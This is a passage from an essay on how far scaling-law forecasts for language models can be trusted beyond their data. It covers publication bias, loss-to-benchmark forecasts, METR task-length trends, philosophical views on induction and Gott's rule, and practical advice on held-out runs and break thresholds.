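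The forecasters themselves reported all the successes in the table. The one forecast that a rival laboratory tested, Kaplan's split, failed. There are too few cases to estimate a success rate, but there is reason to suspect that the published record is too favourable.

Published forecasts could look much more accurate than forecasts in general if laboratories report only their successes. Suppose 20 laboratories forecast the loss of their next model, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2%. If only those with errors below 0.5% publish, about four do so, and their average error is about 0.25%. The average error of all 20 is about 1.6%, more than six times larger. Nobody knows how selective publication really is. Laboratories have commercial reasons to keep both good and bad forecasts private, and an engineer who sees a run miss its curve will often look for a bug,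 fix it and start again, which leaves no failed forecast to report.

Many papers also contain no forecast that could fail. Uslu and colleagues note that earlier scaling studies of jets fitted a curve to all the available runs and reported its exponents. Published failures can be unrepresentative too. Xiao's examples, for instance, appear in a paper written to argue that small-scale comparisons mislead. Registering forecasts publicly solves the problem only if projects do so for every large run and report every result. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it hoped registering forecasts before large training runs would become a common goal. Marin's two forecasts are a start, but cover only a small part of the field.

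### From loss to abilities

People who pay for a large model usually care about what it can do, and a good loss forecast can still miss that. Suppose a short program needs 20 particular tokens to be right, and let ℓ be the model's average loss on them. The probability of getting them all right is

pass rate = e^(−20ℓ)

With ℓ = 0.05, the pass rate is 37%. If ℓ is higher by 0.02, about the difference that Kaplan and colleagues expected between random seeds, the pass rate falls to 25%. A barely visible error in the loss can therefore change the score a lot. Those 20 tokens are also a tiny part of all text, so the average loss could match its forecast exactly even if ℓ did not.

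Taking logarithms makes the score easier to forecast, because −log(pass rate) is 20ℓ and follows a power law if ℓ does. OpenAI used a formula of this type for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and fitted it to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered the forecasts internally before GPT-4's training ended. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It plots the forecast for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate. It says the other forecasts were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

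The method works only if every model in the fit solves each problem at least occasionally, so it can't forecast an ability that the small models lack entirely. Trends can also reverse. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a past bet by its odds rather than its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 did much better.

Outside forecasters have had less success. *Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions After the Release of GPT-4* reviews its author's forecast, based on an estimate of GPT-4's loss, that the model would score 79.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so the forecast was right that it would beat the previous record of 75.2% but predicted less than half of the improvement.

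When the training data stay the same, loss may be a better guide to a model's abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture. A forecaster still has to make a second extrapolation, from loss to abilities, because no model has yet reached the predicted loss. Lourie and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

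In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of two-step forecast on 30 benchmarks. They used small models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's loss on each task, then converted the predicted loss into a score. The error was only about 2% to 3% on four of the benchmarks, including MMLU. Errors tended to be larger where the score fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of training (correlation 0.65). This fluctuation accounts for about 43% of the variation in error between benchmarks, and much of the rest may come from the forecasting method or the tasks.

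For tasks that require a written answer, the gap in scale between the fitted models and the target matters more. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) finds that pass-rate forecasts are useful when made from models within about a factor of 100 of the target's scale, and unreliable when made from smaller ones. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging the loss over all tokens discards information needed for forecasting, and that no single equation fits every task. It instead uses a neural network trained to forecast scores from the losses on individual tokens. This may forecast better, but it is further from a simple law that a mechanism could explain.

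### Trends over calendar time

Some widely quoted forecasts of AI progress extrapolate over time instead of scale. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person, and measures the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length doubled about every 207 days. The January 2026 table in *Time Horizon 1.1* gives 89 days for data since 2024. Task length grows about 3.4-fold in a year at the slower rate and about 17-fold at the faster rate.

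The difference depends heavily on the period chosen, since the same table gives 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Either the trend sped up around 2024 or a single exponential never described it well. Either way, someone who extended the older line would have underestimated the newer models.

This does not count as a failed scaling law, because the curve doesn't isolate one variable. Suppose task length grows as C^k, where C is compute, and developers double C every T months. Task length then doubles every T/k months. If developers start doubling compute only every 2T months, task length doubles every 2T/k months, even though the relation between compute and task length hasn't changed.

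Training methods also change over time. tmychow estimates that GPT-4o and a 2024 version of Claude Sonnet were 4 to 8 times smaller than GPT-4 but performed at least as well, and that later models improved greatly through reinforcement learning on their written reasoning. METR's trend includes the effects of such changes, while a scaling curve would need new runs and a new fit. Forecasting task length several years ahead therefore also involves forecasting budgets, chip supply and new research ideas.

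## How much weight a forecast far beyond the data deserves

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extended to 10,000 times the compute of the runs behind it, further than any other successful forecast in the previous section. Companies that plan data centres years ahead may want to forecast further still. They can't determine from the measured losses how far the curve will hold, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. In the worked example L = 2 + 1.5·x^(−0.3), with runs at x = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, a second curve could follow the first up to x = 1,000 and then stay at 2.19. Both curves fit all four runs but give different losses for any larger x.

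### Green, grue and the choice of variable

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds not examined by then are blue.

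Goodman argued that the date in grue's definition doesn't make grue artificial, because which definitions mention a date depends on the words we start with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would have to mention the date to define green.

The curve that goes flat at x = 1,000 is an ordinary power law in another variable, though it looks artificial because it too singles out one scale. If z is the smaller of x and 1,000, the curve is L = 2 + 1.5·z^(−0.3). And z may be the better variable. Suppose x counts training tokens in billions, only 1,000 billion tokens of distinct text exist, and repeating text doesn't lower the loss. Then z is the amount of distinct text used in training, and the loss depends on z. An analyst can't learn this from runs that never repeated any text. Kaplan and colleagues faced a similar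 choice of variable when they decided whether to count embedding parameters, and their decision changed the forecast.

### What simplicity can justify

Scientists usually choose the simpler curve. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994), the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued that statistics can justify this habit. A curve with more adjustable constants can bend to follow the noise in one set of measurements, and that noise will be different next time. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike had worked out how large a correction this requires. His criterion scores a model by

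log-likelihood − d

where the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data, and d is its number of adjustable constants.

Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* illustrates the idea with a random sample of 100 people, 57 of them female. A model that fixes the female share of the population at 50% has no constants to adjust. A model that instead fits the share to the sample sets it at 57% and raises the log-likelihood by 0.98. Akaike's criterion subtracts a penalty of 1 for that adjustable constant, so the 50% model scores slightly better.

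Akaike's correction concerns average performance over repetitions of the same procedure, which for a scaling law would mean training again at the same scales with new random seeds. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020) point out in *Assessing prediction error at interpolation and extrapolation points* that error at the measured points is not the relevant error for predictions elsewhere.

The difference can be large. Suppose an analyst has five runs spread evenly over two factors of ten, with a known floor and noise of σ in the logarithm of the excess loss. The analyst fits either a straight line on logarithmic axes or a curve with one extra constant for a bend. If the true relation bends slightly and steadily, but stays within about half of σ of the best straight line at the measured scales, the line and the curve will predict repeated runs about equally well.

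| True relation | Fit | Typical error at the measured scales | Typical error two factors of ten beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight line | 0.6σ | 1.9σ |
| Straight | Curve | 0.8σ | 9.3σ |
| Slightly bent | Straight line | 0.8σ | 9.3σ |
| Slightly bent | Curve | 0.8σ | 9.3σ |

The simpler fit forecasts well only if the relation is straight, and five runs can hardly show whether it is. Akaike's criterion helps even less with a sudden break. The power law with one break has three more constants than the power law with a floor. If the break lies far beyond the data, both fit the data equally well, but the one with the break scores 3 points lower because of its extra constants, regardless of what is known about how much text is left.

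Norton adds that the derivation assumes the truth lies within the model under test. He concludes that simplicity has no general power to identify the truth, and that people who appeal to it are indirectly relying on background facts. If he is right, a planner who extends a power law because it is simple relies on an unstated belief that nothing important changes at larger scales. A mechanism might give a reason for that belief.

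### The case for relying on a mechanism

James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that a relation can explain something if it keeps holding when someone intervenes to change one of its quantities. He called this invariance, and it comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes accounts of this type, in which the laws of biology or economics differ from universal laws only in holding over a limited range of conditions. One of its examples is a power law in which the number of species on an island grows with the island's area A as c·A^z. The constants c and z depend on the kind of species and the group of islands, so an ecologist who moves to another group needs new ones.

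Each training run at a new scale is an intervention, so a fit establishes a scaling law's invariance only across the scales it includes. A mechanism can support forecasts further beyond those scales if its parts take less compute to test than the whole. For example, in the theory that derives the exponent from word correlations, the exponent for WikiText should change once a model can use correlations beyond about 32 tokens. If the model can currently use correlations only up to 10 tokens, the theory's formula predicts that change at about nine times more data. Counting pairs of words at longer distances takes almost no compute compared with training a large model.

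Daniel Steel examined a similar problem in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book on extrapolation in biology and social science. Toxicologists test substances on animals to learn about people. But to know whether an animal is a good guide, they seem to need to know already how the substance affects people, which would make the animal test unnecessary. Steel proposes comparing the two species only at the steps of the mechanism where they are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on grain, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice, mainly because mice detoxify it much more effectively at a late step. People resemble rats at that step, so rats are the better guide.

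Planners of large training runs face the same circle, because the surest way to learn whether a run 1,000 times larger will behave like the small ones is to carry it out. Following Steel's method, they could check the doubtful steps separately. Someone who accepts the superposition account, for example, could briefly train a very wide network and measure whether the overlaps between features still shrink as 1/m, where m is the width. Such a test helps only if the account is right about which steps matter.

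Even when we know the correct mechanism, we can't list every exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from Canfield and Lehrer, in which a thread breaks when it carries more than it can bear, unless a magnet holds up the weight. We could add "and there is no magnet" to the law, but something else could interfere, and the list would never end. Knowing the mechanism can therefore reduce the risk that a forecast fails unexpectedly, but can't remove it.

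### The case for relying on the track record

The proposed mechanisms' predictions vary too widely to improve the forecast itself. The predicted exponents for tokens are about 0.15, 0.33 and 0.5. With a thousand times more data, these would cut the excess loss by factors of about 3, 10 and 32. The exponents that researchers have fitted to the Chinchilla runs, from 0.28 to 0.41, would cut it by factors of 7 to 17. So the fits, despite their faults, currently narrow the forecast more than the theories do.

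A record of successful forecasts is better evidence than a good fit. Many philosophers accept some version of predictivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* defines as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it. This view makes practical sense for scaling laws, because an analyst can choose the functional form and drop awkward runs until the curve fits, but can't adjust the curve to match a run that hasn't happened yet.

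But success under one set of conditions may not carry over to another. Norton mentions the Greek myth of Demeter and Persephone, which correctly predicted that fertile and barren seasons would keep alternating. Someone who relied on the myth in the southern hemisphere would have expected summer in the middle of winter. The tilt of the earth's axis explains both the alternation and the reversal. The myth also offered a mechanism, a goddess's grief for her daughter, but nobody had tested it apart from the seasons it was supposed to explain. For now, the track record of scaling laws also seems a better guide than their mechanisms, because the parts of those mechanisms that matter most at large scale are untested.

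### Where the relation could end

A planner can list some likely ends to the scaling trend without a complete theory. The most obvious is running out of text. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That is about eight times the 36 trillion or so tokens that Alibaba used to train its Qwen3 models in 2025. If tokens grow as the square root of compute, the stock is enough for about 70 times more compute, or 1.8 factors of ten. The low and high estimates of the stock give about 8 and 800 times more compute.

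If fresh text ran out, the scaling trend would probably end gradually. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes through the same text lowered the loss almost as much as fresh text would, but that further passes added less and less. A planner can model this decline with a separate equation, but a curve fitted only to fresh text will predict too low a loss as the repetition increases.

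Developers who run short of web text may turn to synthetic text, more computer code or other languages, which would change the mix of data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* notes that a new data distribution or training procedure can change both the floor and the exponent. The old runs would then provide little evidence about the new curve.

A third possibility is that the floor comes to dominate the loss. In the worked example, the excess loss falls to 0.02 at x ≈ 1.8 million, where it is about as small as the variation in loss between random seeds. The power law might continue beyond that, but single runs could no longer show it, and the next tenfold increase in x would lower the loss by only 0.01.

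The hardest end to foresee is a change of regime inside the learning process. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* describes a close relative of the skills model, in which each feature of the data adds to the loss until the network has seen it. If there are only finitely many features, the power law stops at some amount of data D_max, by which the network has seen even the rarest. Treating each feature as either seen or unseen, the loss before that point is

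L = E + A·(D^(−α) − D_max^(−α))

or, rearranged,

L = (E − A·D_max^(−α)) + A·D^(−α)

This is exactly a power law with a lower floor. An analyst who fits the usual equation will get a perfect match, with no trend in the residuals, but the fitted floor will be one that no model can reach. If the worked example had such an end at x = 100,000, the fitted floor would be 1.95, and the loss would fall along the curve to 2.00 and stop. When features turn up by chance, the corner is less sharp, but the curve departs noticeably from the power law only within about the last factor of ten. A track record can't reveal D_max in advance, but knowledge of the mechanism could. As with the spectrum of a linear model, researchers could calculate D_max long before any run approached it if they could count the features separately. However, nobody knows how to count everything a language model could learn.

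### A rough model of trust

Suppose a relation has held over k factors of ten, and we know nothing about where it will break. How likely is it to hold for m more? Gott (1993) proposed a rule for a similar question about time. Most moments in a thing's life are ordinary, and if we come across it at one of them, we are equally likely to be anywhere between its beginning and its end.

To apply this to scale, let T be the total number of factors of ten over which the relation will turn out to hold. If k/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, then

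P(T ≥ k + m) = P(k/T ≤ k/(k + m)) = k/(k + m)

| Factors of ten so far (k) | 1 more | 2 more | 3 more | 6 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The formula looks as if it needs almost no assumptions, but it depends on a strong one about T. As Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, explain, Gott combined a log-uniform prior, in which the probability of T is proportional to 1/T, with a randomly placed moment of observation, which contributes another factor of 1/T. The result is proportional to 1/T², and

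k × ∫ from k+m to ∞ of dT/T² = k/(k + m)

The log-uniform prior alone doesn't give this answer, and it gives no definite answer unless someone sets an upper limit on T. For k = 4 and m = 3, a limit of 20 factors of ten gives 0.65 and a limit of 100 factors of ten gives 0.83.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, rejects the combination because long-lasting things are more likely to be in progress when we look, which cancels the extra 1/T. Learning something's age then only rules out shorter lifetimes, and the rest of the forecast depends on our prior. Gott's rule would require a prior proportional to 1/T².

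For scaling laws, there is a fairly natural way to arrive at that prior. Suppose the relation has the same chance of breaking in each small stretch of logarithmic scale, at a rate of h per factor of ten. It survives k factors of ten with probability e^(−hk). If every value of h was equally plausible at the start, then after k factors of ten its density is k·e^(−hk), and the chance of surviving m more is

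∫ from 0 to ∞ of k·e^(−hk)·e^(−hm) dh = k/(k + m)

This version doesn't assume that researchers observe the law at a random moment. That is an advantage, because they stop at the scale they can afford rather than at a random point in the range where the law holds.

It still has serious weaknesses. One is that its result depends on measuring scale in factors of ten. For runs from x = 1 to x = 10,000, applying Gott's rule to x itself gives a chance of only about 0.1 that the relation holds to x = 100,000, and 0.001 that it holds to 10 million. On the logarithmic scale, the chances are 0.80 and 0.57. Logarithms seem more sensible because researchers raise scale by multiplying it, but the losses don't require that choice, just as the emeralds don't require us to prefer green.

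The rule also ignores obvious limits. With k = 4, it gives about a 5% chance that the relation will hold for another 80 factors of ten, which would take more parameters than there are atoms in the observable universe. Caves argues that the rule is suitable only when nobody can identify a relevant timescale. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not reach twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of doing so, and Caves offered two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

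Gott's rule does better across large groups. Gott reports that his 95% range was right for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993, with one case still undecided. Caves accepts that the rule works on average for a sample chosen without regard to age, but a planner has only one scaling law and knows how far it has held.

The value of k can be misleading too. Monton and Kierland defend the general idea that things which have lasted longer tend to last longer still, but they warn about selection effects. A wedding guest, for example, shouldn't predict a short marriage just because it is one minute old, since the guest came to see it begin. With scaling laws, the selection tends to work the other way, because analysts often leave out small runs that miss the line and are more likely to publish laws that held. A published k is therefore not a random sample of how long such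 relations last. *Against the Copernicans* (2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, objects more generally to getting precise probabilities from very little data. It would be safer to read 0.57 as "about even" than as a measurement.

### How further knowledge changes the number

The constant-rate version is useful mainly because a planner can add information to it. The table starts from k = 4. All its inputs except the text estimate are invented for illustration.

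| What the planner knows | Chance of holding for 1 more factor of ten | For 3 more |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the relation has held so far | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Fresh text runs out after 1.8 factors of ten | 0.80 | 0 |
| Comparable curves broke 4 times in 40 factors of ten | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Comparable curves broke 10 times in 40 factors of ten | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| A tested mechanism rules out half the risk | 0.89 | 0.73 |
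| The same mechanism, with an even chance of being wrong | 0.84 | 0.65 |

A known limit has the largest effect, because it reduces the chance to zero for any forecast beyond it, but does not affect nearer forecasts. If the limit is uncertain, the planner multiplies the chance by the probability that the limit lies beyond the forecast. An even chance that the training text lasts for three more factors of ten would reduce 0.57 to 0.29.

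A record of comparable curves replaces the assumption that every break rate is equally plausible. If these curves, including this one, covered K factors of ten in total and broke j times, the chance that this curve continues without a break for another m factors of ten becomes (K/(K + m))^(j+1). The record has to include failures, which laboratories seldom publish.

A tested mechanism rules out some causes of a break. If the planner has checked that the relevant conditions will still hold at the larger scale, and this removes a share s of the risk, the chance of no break becomes k/(k + (1 − s)·m). With s at one half, the chance for three more factors of ten rises from 0.57 to 0.73. If the mechanism has only an even chance of being right, about half of that gain disappears. A mechanism therefore justifies extrapolating further, but how much further depends on how well researchers have tested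 it.

None of these figures measures how much a break would matter. Suppose the exponent in the worked example drops from 0.3 to 0.2 at x = 10,000. At x = 1,000,000, the test loss is then 2.038 instead of the forecast 2.024, an error of 0.7%, but reaching the forecast loss would take ten times the scale.

### What a forecaster should do and report

The simplest precaution is to hold out the largest runs, so that the held-out range is at least as wide as the gap between the data and the intended forecast. If the runs span four orders of magnitude and the forecast reaches two further, an analyst can fit the lower two, predict the upper two, and then refit to all the runs. The analyst should choose the functional form before looking at the held-out runs.

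The forecast should also be a range. Lee and colleagues note that most methods for extrapolating scaling laws produce a single curve, which they consider too risky a basis for spending decisions. The range should cover several functional forms and, for each, the fits that are nearly as good as the best one, since their predictions can differ greatly at scales far beyond the data. Even a wide range leaves out breaks that none of the forms can describe, so the forecaster should state the chance of a break separately.

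The main drawback of extrapolating in steps is delay, because the earlier runs add little compute. If each run uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier runs together use only about 11% as much as the last. Monton and Kierland's check of Gott's rule implies that stepping doesn't change the odds at the outset. With k = 4, the chance that the trend survives one factor of ten and then two more is 4/5 × 5/7, or 4/7, the same as for a single jump. But if the first step succeeds, the chance of surviving all three rises from 0.57 to 0.71, and if it fails, the planner finds out before starting the largest run.

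Each step needs a definition of failure, written down before the run. If the floor is known and the curve is fitted to five runs spaced evenly on a log scale over a hundredfold range, the gap between forecast and result at ten times the largest scale has a standard deviation of about 1.7σ, where σ is the noise in a single run. This figure includes noise in the new run. A reasonable rule is to declare a break if the gap exceeds twice that, or 3.3σ. With noise of 5% in the excess loss, the threshold is about 17%, and a change in the exponent from 0.30 to 0.23 just beyond the data would only just reach it. Repeating the new run helps little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the fitted curve.
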